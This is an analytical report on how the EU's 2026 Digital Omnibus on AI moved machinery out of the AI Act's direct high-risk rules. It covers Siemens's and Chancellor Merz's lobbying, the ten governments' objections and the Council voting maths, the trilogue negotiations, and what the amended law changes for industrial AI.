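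Both figures estimate the cost of complying with the AI Act, including the parts that no machinery law covers, so they don't measure the cost of double regulation. A company selling recruitment software would face many of the same costs, even though it has no product law for the Act to duplicate. A machine builder may well pay less than estimated, because it probably already has a quality management system that it can extend. The certification cost is also uncertain for machinery. Parliament and Council confirmed in recital 20 that where product law lets a maker follow harmonised standards and assess its own product, the maker can still do so if the product has a high-risk AI component.

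The estimates are more useful for showing the risk to small companies. Much of the cost is about the same however many machines a company sells. If a firm sells 20 specialised machines with the same AI system, €319,000 comes to about €16,000 per machine, compared with about €160 if it sells 2,000. Siemens can easily afford that, but a family firm might leave the AI out, making its machines less capable or, if the AI was there to protect people, less safe.

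The statement also mentions compliance costs of €500 billion a year across the EU economy. DIGITALEUROPE estimated this itself by scaling up a 2014 figure to the present size of the economy. The estimate covers all regulation and provides no information about the AI Act.

### The Siemens warning

Roland Busch made the most widely quoted argument for lighter rules in an interview with Bloomberg at the fair on 20 April. In The Star's version, he warned that Siemens would put the United States and China first for AI investment if the EU did not change its rules. He also warned, without that condition, that most of the company's €1 billion for industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Busch said he could not justify to shareholders putting money into "an environment where I'm being held back", and he considered the Commission's proposed changes too limited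 to help much.

Siemens had already announced the money in its November 2025 strategy presentation, when it promised more than €1 billion over three years to expand its AI products. That is roughly €330 million a year for a group with annual revenue of €78.9 billion. In the same presentation, Siemens named the United States, China and India as "key focus countries", explaining that it grows where markets grow, and promised to keep investing in Europe, especially Germany. The list concerned the business as a whole and not the AI budget, but it weakens the argument that European regulation is the reason for Siemens's interest in those countries.

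Siemens was also expanding its AI business in China before Busch spoke. In late March, more than 2,000 customers and partners came to its summit in Beijing, where it presented 26 products for the Chinese market and an expanded partnership with the cloud provider Alibaba. Henrik Bork, who runs a China consultancy in Beijing and so has an interest in such ties, describes the event in All About Industries. He points out that China has six million manufacturing companies, which the government is pushing to adopt AI. He also reports Busch's complaint that some Chinese partners hesitated to share the factory data needed to train industrial models, an obstacle that changing EU rules would not remove.

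On the day of the interview, Siemens launched its new AI agent for automation engineering in Hanover and put it on sale. Siemens (2026) said the launch was part of the €1 billion programme and that more than 100 companies in 19 countries had tested the product. The agent would not normally be high-risk, so at least one prominent product of the programme could reach the market without the relief Busch was asking for.

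Busch criticised the Data Act alongside the AI Act, and his remark to Bloomberg that it was "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data was about data rules. The Data Act governs who may use the data that connected products generate, and taking industrial AI out of the AI Act would not have changed it.

Siemens's later announcements don't show how it divided the €1 billion. In July 2026 it announced €300 million for power equipment plants in Frankfurt and Offenbach, with up to 700 new jobs by the end of 2030. In August it announced more than $200 million for two factories in Georgia and Texas, with more than 1,500 jobs across the country. Both investments serve the boom in AI data centres, but they pay for factories that make electrical equipment, not for developing industrial AI. In October Siemens presented new AI systems, developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA, at its electronics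 factory in Erlangen, which it called a "global blueprint", so it was evidently still introducing AI in Germany.

After the EU changed the law, Busch still called overregulation the biggest obstacle, particularly at European level, in a November dpa interview (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf*, 2026). His specific demand had shifted to data. He wanted manufacturers to be able to use the data from their products, and he wanted the law to protect trade secrets effectively. He also called for a single European market in place of 27 sets of national rules. He said industrial AI did not need huge subsidies, because German companies would develop it themselves.

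The warning shows what Busch wanted from Brussels during the negotiations, but it does not establish that the AI Act moved an investment. A company can dislike a law and still have stronger reasons for investing in another country. Showing the law's effect would take further evidence, such as a project that Siemens had planned for Europe and then placed elsewhere, with the rules as the deciding reason. Busch named no such project in the published interview.

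### Factory AI and consumer AI

Busch also objected that EU law treats industrial AI like consumer applications. This is not true of the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. A camera that guards a dangerous press may therefore face much stricter rules than a consumer chatbot.

A more careful argument is that factories need less protection because the people in them are professionals. BDI applied it to the transparency rules, saying that contracts, documentation and established procedures already keep business customers informed. It asked legislators not to impose "consumer-level requirements on industrial use cases". The argument has some merit, because a manufacturer buying a robot can demand test results, hire an engineer to check them and sue the supplier, while a person downloading an app is unlikely to do any of these. But the worker who stands next to the robot is not a party to the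 contract between the manufacturer and the supplier.

Comparing workers with consumers often weakens the case for lighter rules, because a machine operator usually cannot choose the machine, while someone who distrusts a shopping assistant can close it. industriAll Europe said its members worked with complex equipment under "intense production pressures" and still faced safety risks despite modern protective devices. It was particularly worried that workers had too little say in how companies design and introduce AI. The union gave no injury figures, and existing accident statistics could hardly settle the question, since they mostly cover machines without AI and the systems in dispute are still new.

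Bloomberg's report of the interview adds that industrial AI generally has to be more precise and reliable than a chatbot. Busch made a similar point to dpa in November, when he described how hard it is to make a technology work predictably in a factory if it can give different answers to the same input. He meant this as a reason for confidence in German engineering, but his description also fits the "unpredictable model behaviour" that recital 37 gives as a reason for AI-specific rules.

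Software that manages workers weakens the argument further. The program that scores welders can't physically injure them, but they can't easily opt out of it either. Because it is industrial AI in the ordinary sense, a general exemption for industrial AI would have freed it from the high-risk duties, but the move to Section B would not. Edinger made a similar point about the AI Act's bans, arguing that a system built to manipulate people should be illegal in the factory hall as well as in the living room.

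Industrial and consumer products are also hard to separate, because the laws in Section A cover both. Machinery law, for example, applies to robotic lawnmowers and power saws sold for garden use. A lawnmower that uses a camera to protect children and keeps learning after sale would raise much the same safety question as a factory robot, except that neither its owner nor the child would have had safety training.

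The industry associations wanted lighter rules for far more than factories. DIGITALEUROPE wanted every sector with its own product safety law to move to Section B, and BDI wanted to merge the two sections completely. These proposals included toys and medical devices. The claim that factory AI is less dangerous, even if true, is no reason to change the rules for toys. HOPE and its co-signatories warned of "a structural gap in protecting children". On medical devices, they cited an acknowledgement in official guidance that the existing medical laws do not explicitly address AI-specific risks, although AI can influence diagnosis and treatment. Doctors and hospitals, who use the devices on patients, wanted to keep the AI Act's direct rules, while the manufacturers' associations COCIR and MedTech Europe signed the industry statement.

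Even when the facts are clear, some disagreement remains about how much risk is acceptable, as in the argument over what counts as a safety component. Parliament and Council justified a narrower definition by saying that the old one could classify systems as high-risk without good reason. industriAll Europe feared "a de facto deregulation" of systems that affect workers' health. Narrowing the definition saves money on some harmless systems but also lets some dangerous ones escape the high-risk rules. Better data would show how many of each there are, but not how many unnecessary audits are worth one avoided injury. Manufacturers bear most of the audit costs and workers suffer the injuries, so it is not surprising that their representatives disagree.

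### One AI law or a dozen

The case for Section B looks stronger on the question of who should write and enforce the rules. Authorities and engineers who know presses will probably write better requirements for AI in presses than people who must also think about exam grading and border control. DIGITALEUROPE wanted "the appropriate sectoral regulatory frameworks and authorities" to handle AI, and BSA expected "a clear and integrated conformity pathway". A company that makes only machines would read one law and deal with one authority.

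Opponents replied that an arrangement that was simple for one company would be complicated for the EU. HOPE and its co-signatories counted around twelve laws that legislators would have to amend to restore the AI requirements sector by sector. Amnesty International and its co-signatories counted thirteen delegated acts (rules the Commission adopts under powers given by a law) in the Parliament's version. Each act could use different wording and take effect at a different time. A supplier that sells the same image recognition software for machines, lifts and medical devices might then have to prove the software's reliability under several sets of rules instead of the AI Act's single set.

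BSA fully supported the move, although one would expect software companies to dislike that prospect. Perhaps they thought the extra work would fit into existing product procedures. They may also have expected the sector rules to be lighter than the AI Act, or at least to arrive later.

Experience with Section B gives some support to the second possibility. Cars, trains and aircraft were in that section from the start, yet two years after the AI Act entered into force, Parliament and Council still wrote that the laws on such products "will, in due course" take up the Act's requirements. This shows that moving a product to Section B can remove the direct duties well before anything replaces them. The products are not necessarily unsafe, because they have their own demanding approval procedures.

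BDI also saw a danger that sector rules would diverge, and wanted legislators to make clear that these rules could not be stricter than the AI Act. industriAll Europe asked for a binding clause guaranteeing that moving machinery law would not reduce workers' protection. Meeting both demands would keep protection at the AI Act's level and change only the law and procedure through which it applies to manufacturers. If VDMA is right that simplification needs no loopholes, the clause industriAll Europe wants should add little to its members' burden.

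The two sides disagree mainly about how well the Commission and the standards organisations would do their work. The likely answer also differs by product. Machinery has a new regulation that already mentions self-evolving behaviour, so its authorities have something to build on. The medical organisations had more reason to worry, given what the official guidance acknowledged about their sector's laws. The general arguments for and against Section B in the letters mostly don't address this difference.

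### A law written too early

Merz had complained in Hanover that Brussels planned its rules before anyone knew how widely companies would use AI. Busch made a more general argument in August, in trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). He said "Wir hinken stets hinterher" (we are always lagging behind), because passing an AI Act or a Data Act takes perhaps two years, and AI models may go through six or eight generations in that time. By the time the law takes effect, he said, the technology has often moved in another direction.

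If anything, Busch understated how long EU legislation takes, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. But a new generation of models does not automatically make a rule obsolete. The high-risk duties require things like suitable data, event logs and a way for people to intervene, whatever kind of model is used. A press operator needs a working stop button whether the model behind the camera dates from 2021 or 2026. Rules that depend on a technical threshold or a list of uses become outdated sooner.

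The AI Act was drafted with this problem in mind. Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of banned practices still fit. Article 7 lets it change the uses in Annex III by delegated act, without a full new law. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These provisions work better for personnel software than for machines, because the Commission has no comparable power to move a product law from Section A to Section B. Parliament and Council have to pass an amendment to do that, so the Act was as rigid as its critics said on the question that mattered most to machine builders.

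Even a full amendment can be fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council signed it less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026. They used it to add a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, a problem that had grown since they adopted the original law.

Companies still had reason to complain about the wait. BDI had warned in February that the ordinary procedure could not produce a postponement before the original date of 2 August 2026. It did, but less than four weeks before that date, and until then companies could not safely plan on the later one. DIGITALEUROPE had proposed a better approach, which was to adopt the delay first, separately from the disputed changes. It pointed out that the EU had done this with its sustainability reporting rules in 2025, when the Commission proposed a postponement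 in February and the Parliament approved it on 3 April.

The most persuasive "too early" argument is that the technical standards were late. The AI Act had set a date for the duties before anyone had finished the standards explaining how to fulfil them. BDI expected up to 35 standards and said a company typically needs at least a year to put even one into practice. Parliament and Council accepted this argument and postponed the high-risk rules. The late standards are a good reason to give companies more time, but they don't show that the duties themselves are wrong, and sector rules would need technical standards too.

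## The negotiations in Brussels and the objection of ten member states

Germany had been asking for changes to the AI Act for almost six months when Merz spoke in Hanover. It submitted a position paper on 23 October 2025, before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November, and sent written comments on 16 January 2026. The dates of both submissions come from the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document that collects remarks from 21 governments.

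The Commission's proposal gave machine builders more time but did not move any product law to a different section of Annex I. The demand to move machinery, or industrial products in general, came from outside the Commission, which resisted it well into April.

### The Council's first answer

Cyprus held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026, which made it responsible for drafting the compromise texts. It presented its first version at the end of January. The other governments responded with 226 pages of comments, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. They argued about sensitive personal data, the registration of AI systems and staff training.

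Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, lists Germany with Bulgaria, Denmark and Finland as favouring "the original timetable". This probably means that the four governments preferred the Commission's proposed timetable to the alternatives from Greece, the Czech Republic and others. The literal reading, that Germany and the other three opposed any postponement, is hard to believe because Denmark wrote later that month that extending the deadlines should remain the main objective of the omnibus.

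According to Ireland's comments, Germany also suggested giving national governments more time, either by extending the deadline for setting up supervisory authorities or by waiting before taking late countries to court. Germany had itself missed the August 2025 deadline, and its bill was still before the Bundestag. In its own February comments, Germany called its views preliminary and referred to its two earlier papers.

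In a separate appeal in February, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and five other governments asked for clarity on where the AI Act and machinery law overlap, and for deadlines that companies could realistically meet. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* called the appeal surprising because the Act already describes its relationship with product law. A government could sign the appeal without wanting any machinery removed from the AI Act.

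On 6 March the Cypriot presidency explained its third draft to the other governments in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026). The draft would add a recital describing how the high-risk requirements fit together with the product laws in Section A. It would also require the Commission to publish guidance that helps companies comply with as little burden as possible. These changes would have given robot makers better instructions without changing their duties.

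The member states' ambassadors to the EU, meeting as the committee known as Coreper, adopted the Council's negotiating position on 13 March. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*, this position curbed the Commission's ambitions. Wildberger was referring to it when he told the Hanover audience that the Council did not go far enough.

### Parliament's proposal

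The European Parliament went much further. Its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties adopted a joint report on 18 March, five days after the Council's decision, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The report would have deleted Section A of Annex I and moved all the product laws listed there to Section B. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* lists this among the most significant changes in the package.

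The idea had strong support on the centre-right. Digital Watch had reported in February that the European People's Party (EPP), to which Merz's CDU belongs, wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors. The liberal group Renew Europe wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI sold between companies, while the European Conservatives and Reformers wanted fewer duties for systems unrelated to safety. Together the three groups came close to a majority. Parliament's two lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari of Sweden, from the EPP, and Michael McNamara of Ireland, from Renew.

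Parliament also proposed narrowing the high-risk class. Under its text, AI used purely for convenience, automation or optimisation would not count as having a safety function unless a failure created a real safety risk. The law firm A&O Shearman compared the two positions as the talks began and found no equivalent in the Council's text. This proposal would have been easier for the Council to accept than deleting Section A, because it changed which systems are high-risk but not which law governs them.

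The full Parliament confirmed its position in late March, and Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) dates the first trilogue to Thursday of the same week, 26 March. On 1 April, *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws* (Bertuzzi, 2026) named Germany and Italy as the two governments that backed Parliament's proposal. Many other governments warned of legal uncertainty, and some were flexible about particular sectors. The Commission opposed changing the framework and was preparing its own compromise.

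Germany supported moving all the Section A laws eighteen days before Merz promised to free industrial AI from restrictive EU rules. Parliament's version covered toys and medical devices as well as machines, so Germany's formal position at the start of April was broader than the chancellor's pledge.

### What the ten governments opposed

Press reports say ten governments objected in a Council document of 15 April: Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. They were opposing the Parliament. If the reported date is right, they were not replying to Merz, who spoke four days later.

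Agence Europe's *EU27 define their 'red lines' for negotiations with European Parliament*, based on a Council working document from the time, reports that several countries strongly opposed merging Sections A and B. They were therefore objecting to a change in legal structure that would end the Act's direct duties for AI in these products.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers, countries butt heads on AI Act's sectoral interplay*, reported on 16 April that some countries feared the merger would weaken protection and fragment compliance, and that they wanted to relieve industry through targeted fixes and clearer guidance instead. The Spanish digital minister, Óscar López, later said, "Spain is in favour of simplification, but not deregulation."

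Spain belonged to both groups of ten. In February it asked the EU to clarify the Act's overlap with machinery law, and in April it objected to removing a whole category of products from the Act's direct reach. These positions are compatible, because a government can want clearer instructions for using two laws together without wanting to abolish one of them. Germany, France, Italy and Poland signed the February appeal but were not among the April objectors. Digital Watch's account does not name the other five February signatories, so some of them may also have objected in April.

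### Whether the ten could have blocked the change

A qualified majority in the Council requires votes in favour from at least 55 percent of the governments (15 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

Any 13 governments can therefore block a law by withholding their support, however small their countries, because that leaves fewer than 15 in favour. A smaller group can block it if it has at least four members and represents more than 35 percent of the EU's population. The four-member minimum prevents three large countries from blocking a law on their own.

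The EU had about 450.4 million inhabitants on 1 January 2025, according to Eurostat, so a blocking group of fewer than 13 governments had to represent more than 157.6 million people. The ten objecting states had about 132 million, including 49 million in Spain.

| Governments withholding support | Number | Population (millions) | Share of EU | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten | 10 | 132 | 29.3% | No |
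| The ten and Hungary | 11 | 141 | 31.4% | No |
| The ten and Poland | 11 | 168 | 37.4% | Yes |
| The ten and France | 11 | 201 | 44.5% | Yes |
| The ten, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta | 13 | 134 | 29.8% | Yes, by number |
| Germany and Italy | 2 | 143 | 31.6% | No |

The ten could not have blocked the change alone. They represented about 26 million too few people, and among the other member states only Germany, France, Italy and Poland were each large enough to close that gap. Any three more governments would also have been enough, whatever their populations. The table includes Hungary because Agence Europe named it among the opponents in early May.

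Germany was no better placed. Germany and Italy together represented more people than the ten did, but they would have needed at least two more governments to form a blocking minority and reject a disappointing compromise. To get Parliament's version through the Council, they would have needed thirteen more governments to vote for it, and no report from April suggests that they had anything like that number. The lack of a majority was a bigger obstacle for Merz than the ten objectors.

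The Commission's resistance also made it harder to change the sections. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Council can normally amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimity, except in conciliation, a late stage that few laws reach. As long as the Commission refused to accept the change, any one of the ten member states could have blocked it at first reading. In practice, the Commission usually accepts what Parliament and the Council agree in a trilogue, and unanimity is then no longer needed. The rule still gave the Commission strong influence over the compromise.

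### From the speech to the failed trilogue

The talks were already stuck three days before the speech. Parliament's negotiators had set out their case in an unofficial paper and rejected a new offer from the Council as insufficient, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026). Merz made his pledge on 19 April, and Wildberger repeated the demand the next day.

On 21 April the Cypriot presidency tried again, with four options that differed in how far the Council would go to meet Parliament on industrial AI (Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026)). The presidency had made its previous offer before Merz spoke and needed a revised mandate for the trilogue on 28 April in any case, so the timing alone does not show that it was responding to him.

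The ambassadors discussed the matter on 22 April. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) covers the discussion in one sentence, noting that they prepared the forthcoming trilogue. Table.Media reported the next day that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were knowingly heading for an open conflict with Parliament. The article included a photograph of the Siemens stand in Hanover and a reminder of Merz's promise.

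In *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*, published the same morning, Bertuzzi (2026) also reported that most countries opposed integrating the AI rules into sectoral laws, but found them flexible about risk classification. "Any weakening" was therefore probably too strong. The governments refused to remove products from the Act's direct scope but would consider classifying fewer of them as high-risk, which offered a possible starting point for a compromise.

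Negotiators talked for twelve hours on 28 April without reaching a deal, Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes Bertuzzi as saying that the talks broke down at around two in the morning over the move from Section A to Section B. Table.Media also reports a dispute over the details of a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, and says that Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise.

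Parliament was not fully united. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had co-led its work on the original AI Act, warned that a complete shift would "fragment the AI Act's horizontal framework into twelve separate compliance logics". He wanted to explore alternatives with the Council. His objection was close to that of the ten governments negotiating against Parliament.

Merz also faced opposition at home. Members of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), his coalition partner, wrote to German members of the European Parliament asking them to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework. They argued that exemptions for particular sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, especially for consumers. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, describes the letter as a sign of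 disagreement with Merz's push.

The letter could have affected Germany's vote in the Council as well as the Parliament. Germany often abstains when its coalition parties disagree about an EU law, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Merz would have been in a weak position to ask other governments to support a change if they doubted that Germany would vote for it.

### How the Council came to accept a change for machinery

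The German government asked for less after the failed trilogue. At an informal meeting of telecommunications ministers in Cyprus on 30 April, Markus Richter, state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, recommended moving "industrial regulation" out of Section A and leaving the rest there. He called for a compromise between cutting bureaucracy and keeping the legal framework clear. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*, which reported his remarks, listed Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary as still opposing Parliament's full proposal.

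Richter's formula was much easier to accept than deleting Section A. It would have kept toys and medical devices, on which consumer groups and doctors had objected most strongly, under the Act's direct rules. It also fitted the wording of the Hanover pledge better than Germany's position at the start of the month, since Merz had spoken only of industrial AI. It is hard to tell from the outside whether Richter was following the chancellor's line, retreating from a position that could not win, or both.

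Before the deal, officials had discussed four ways to resolve the dispute, according to Agence Europe. They could limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already gave equivalent protection, publish guidance on combining the procedures, classify fewer AI systems in products as high-risk, or change how the Act applied to products. The deal used all four. It allowed the Commission to limit duplicate requirements, required guidance, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and ended the Act's direct application to products covered by one product law, the Machinery Regulation.

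The strongest reason for both sides to settle was that, without an agreement, the rules for high-risk uses would apply from 2 August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. Finland had warned in February that extra issues could push the adoption of the omnibus closer to that date. Governments that disliked Parliament's proposal also wanted the postponement, and they could only get it in a text that Parliament accepted. Kokalari and McNamara likewise needed the governments' agreement, because their industrial supporters needed the delay even more than Section B. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital policy, said on 5 May that she was "very confident" of a solution the next day.

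The two sides had little else to trade, since a European source told Agence Europe that they were already close on regulatory test environments, the powers of the Commission's AI Office and new bans. Like Parliament, governments wanted a ban on sexual deepfakes, which Spain had proposed within the Council, so agreeing to it was hardly a concession. The dispute over product law had to be settled by a compromise in that area. Machinery was the obvious choice because it was the sector whose overlap with the AI Act ten governments had raised in February, and some of the April sceptics had been willing to consider particular sectors.

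France's position probably helped, although the evidence is indirect. France had signed the February appeal, and it is not among the ten objectors or on Agence Europe's list of early May. However, Bertuzzi's report of 1 April names only Germany and Italy as supporters of Parliament's version. This suggests that France wanted relief for machinery without the full shift. As the table shows, France could have given the ten a comfortable blocking minority by joining them. Poland, which had also signed the February appeal, could have done the same. With neither country firmly opposed, the ten had good reason to settle for a limited exception.

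The ambassadors met again on Wednesday 6 May, and the trilogue resumed that evening. The negotiators reached a deal after nine hours, shortly after 4 a.m. on 7 May. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) noted that critics saw the deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech. That description does not fit the machinery change well, since its main supporters were German manufacturers and their associations.

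Parliament gave up more of its opening position on the product laws than the Council did. It had wanted to move all twelve, but only one was moved. The Council had offered a recital and guidance, but accepted a change in the law for machinery and a narrower high-risk class. The structure the ten governments had defended stayed in place for the other eleven laws.

### The votes in May and June

Government sources told Table.Media that Germany had hoped for more improvements but would still approve the result. EU ambassadors endorsed it on 13 May (Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026)). Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI) (first reading)* (2026). By then, the law's title listed the Machinery Regulation among the laws it would amend, in addition to the AI Act and an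 aviation regulation, which were the only two listed in March.

The Council gave the AI omnibus its final approval on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and health ministers. This is normal, because ministers can adopt laws outside their own field without debate once the ambassadors have agreed on them. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) list no votes against the omnibus and no abstentions, so none of the governments that had objected in April voted against it. They could still have done so, since the minutes show that Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden voted against a regulation on farmers' position in the food supply chain in the same session, and Germany abstained.

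Three statements accompany the decision. Belgium made its agreement conditional on the ban on AI systems that generate sexual content without consent. Greece, one of the ten, praised the balance between simplification and fundamental rights and complained only about a four-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content. The Commission welcomed the agreement but was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines Parliament and Council had set for its follow-up work on product law. Germany attached statements to two other laws that day, on farming and on scrapped vehicles, but put no objection to the AI rules for industry on record.

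The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

### How much the speech mattered

Merz's speech added his authority and a memorable metaphor to a demand that Germany had already made. Berlin had submitted a position paper in October, joined the appeal on machinery in February and supported Parliament's version by 1 April. Its position was already clear from reports on the negotiations.

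The other governments did not give way after Merz's speech. Three days later, their ambassadors refused to move product laws. EU leaders met informally in Cyprus on 23 and 24 April, which gave Merz a chance to press his case in person, but positions were unchanged the following week, when the trilogue failed on this point nine days after the speech. Any effect the speech had came later and less directly.

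The speech could have affected the negotiations in two ways. A chancellor who promises something in front of the country's industrialists makes it harder for his diplomats to return with nothing. Other governments know this, and they may have been more willing to offer Germany an exception for machinery because Merz had made it a matter of prestige. The speech may also have strengthened Kokalari's position by assuring her group that the government of the EU's largest member state would support firmness. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the machinery change as an amendment presented at short notice that long remained contentious. Political pressure from a large country can influence whether such a late and contested change is adopted.

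The speech also had drawbacks. It drew public attention to the gap between Merz and the SPD, and it tied a technical question about product law to German industrial interests, which was unlikely to win over Denmark or Slovenia. The deal can be explained without the speech, since the August deadline, Parliament's insistence and the February group's interest in machinery all pointed towards roughly this compromise. Showing that the speech was decisive would require evidence that it changed a government's position, and neither the reports from the talks nor the Council's papers contain any. It seems most likely that Merz restated a position Germany already held, and perhaps improved its chances somewhat.

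### German demands since the deal

The German government got less than it wanted, but it can pursue the rest through the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review already under way of how the EU's technology laws work together. Digital Watch reported in February that policymakers expected broader changes to the industrial AI rules to come up again in that review, because the omnibus had to be finished by August and left no time to reopen the main debates. Two of Germany's April requests would fit into the review. Wildberger had asked for an end to double requirements in all industries that the EU already regulates, but the deal settled this only for machinery. Merz had said he was open to changes in EU privacy law.

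In public, members of the government have since talked more about using AI than about the AI Act. In August the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, promoted industrial AI that makes machines more independent and warned that Germany must not squander this opportunity (Schwarzwälder Bote's *Technologie*).

At the federal government's Digital Summit in early November, Merz's central message was that AI must serve people and follow human values, as Kerl (2026), in *Merz*, reported for the CDU's website. According to the news portal freenet's *Merz* (2026), he acknowledged that AI often develops faster than politicians can act, but did not see this as a reason for haste at any price. In Hanover in April, he had instead used that speed as an argument against the EU's rules.

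## What the amended law changed for industrial AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. A few lines near the end of its amendments to the AI Act contain the change that German machine builders had pushed for. These lines delete machinery law from Section A of Annex I and add the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Many of the regulation's amendments concern other matters, such as the powers of the Commission's AI Office and the ban on sexual deepfakes.

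### Machinery in Section B

Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Article 6(1) still determines whether a system is high-risk. Article 60a, which is new, covers testing under real conditions. Articles 102 to 112 are final provisions, including those on reviews of the Act and on systems already on the market.

The AI Act therefore doesn't require the maker of a robot with such a system to check the system's training data or report serious incidents. Authorities also can't impose the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for neglecting such duties. National penalties for breaches of machinery law apply instead.

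The move affects only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. A chatbot that explains error messages on a control panel stays under the Act's transparency rules.

Machine makers also lose some advantages. Under the amended Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model or software for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access it will provide. Article 25 does not apply to Section B products, so a small robot maker that buys its vision model from a large software company has to negotiate for test results without the help of that requirement.

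Testing has also become more complicated for machine makers. The omnibus lets makers of lifts or medical devices test high-risk AI under real conditions before sale, following rules in the AI Act itself. Machine makers can run such tests under the new Article 60a, but only in member states that choose to allow them and adopt a framework for them. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, an officially supervised test environment, by 2 August 2027. The sandbox rules will cover machinery only once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

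### The requirements the Commission has to write

Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation now obliges the Commission to reintroduce requirements for high-risk AI through delegated acts that add them to the regulation's Annex III, which sets out the safety requirements for all machines. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and "ensure a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act.

They must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also reflect the relevant parts of Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, keeping logs, monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents. Together, these rules make up most of what the AI Act would have directly required of machine makers.

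The word "relevant" gives the Commission some discretion, and the drafting will be awkward. Annex III covers how a machine is designed and built, so a company's duty to report an accident two years after the sale does not fit easily. The annex also deals with health and safety, while the AI Act protects fundamental rights too. The new requirements should cover a camera that recognises people with dark skin less reliably than others, because the error puts those people in danger. A bias that treats workers unfairly without endangering them may not fit into the annex.

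The law does not require the Commission to carry over Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for companies that use high-risk AI. One requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Machinery law is addressed to the companies that make and sell machines, so it is not an obvious place for a duty on employers. Workplace safety law still applies, and German works councils have their own information rights on AI, but the AI Act's EU-wide duty to inform workers no longer covers high-risk AI in machines. This may be the most tangible loss for industriAll Europe's members, who wanted more say over AI at work, and it is easy to overlook because no clause of the omnibus mentions it.

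### What counts as a safety component

Legislators kept the old definition of a safety component word for word and only added a clause at the end, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. Under this clause, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

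A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council add that a system does not acquire a safety function merely because it is built into a regulated product. But under Article 6(1b), the exclusion does not apply if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended.

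For most industrial AI, the amendment confirms in binding law what the Commission had already concluded in its draft guidelines. The combustion software in a gas appliance still counts as a safety component, for example, while the camera that sorts out faulty castings still does not. The amendment helps companies that have to defend their classification, but it removes few systems from the high-risk class.

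The amended law may be narrower where only property is at risk. The definition mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety", so optimisation software that could wreck a furnace without hurting anyone no longer seems to count as high-risk. industriAll Europe's fear of "a de facto deregulation" was more plausible before the final text, which kept the part of the definition that protects workers from dangerous failures.

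Article 6(1c) makes a smaller change, mainly for wireless devices. A product's AI no longer counts as high-risk just because the product needs outside assessment for possible radio interference.

The new law also somewhat strengthens the Commission's position in the dispute over Part B of the machinery list. Article 43(3) now expressly allows makers who can choose self-assessment to do so even when their product contains a high-risk AI system. This rule would have little purpose if having that choice kept the AI out of the high-risk class. But it covers only the laws left in Section A, so a press maker can still argue that having the choice does keep its AI out of that class, though with less chance of success than before.

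### Relief for the products left in Section A

Eleven product laws remain in Section A, including those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Makers of products covered by these laws may get relief under the new Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit individual duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. The Commission can limit a duty only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection.

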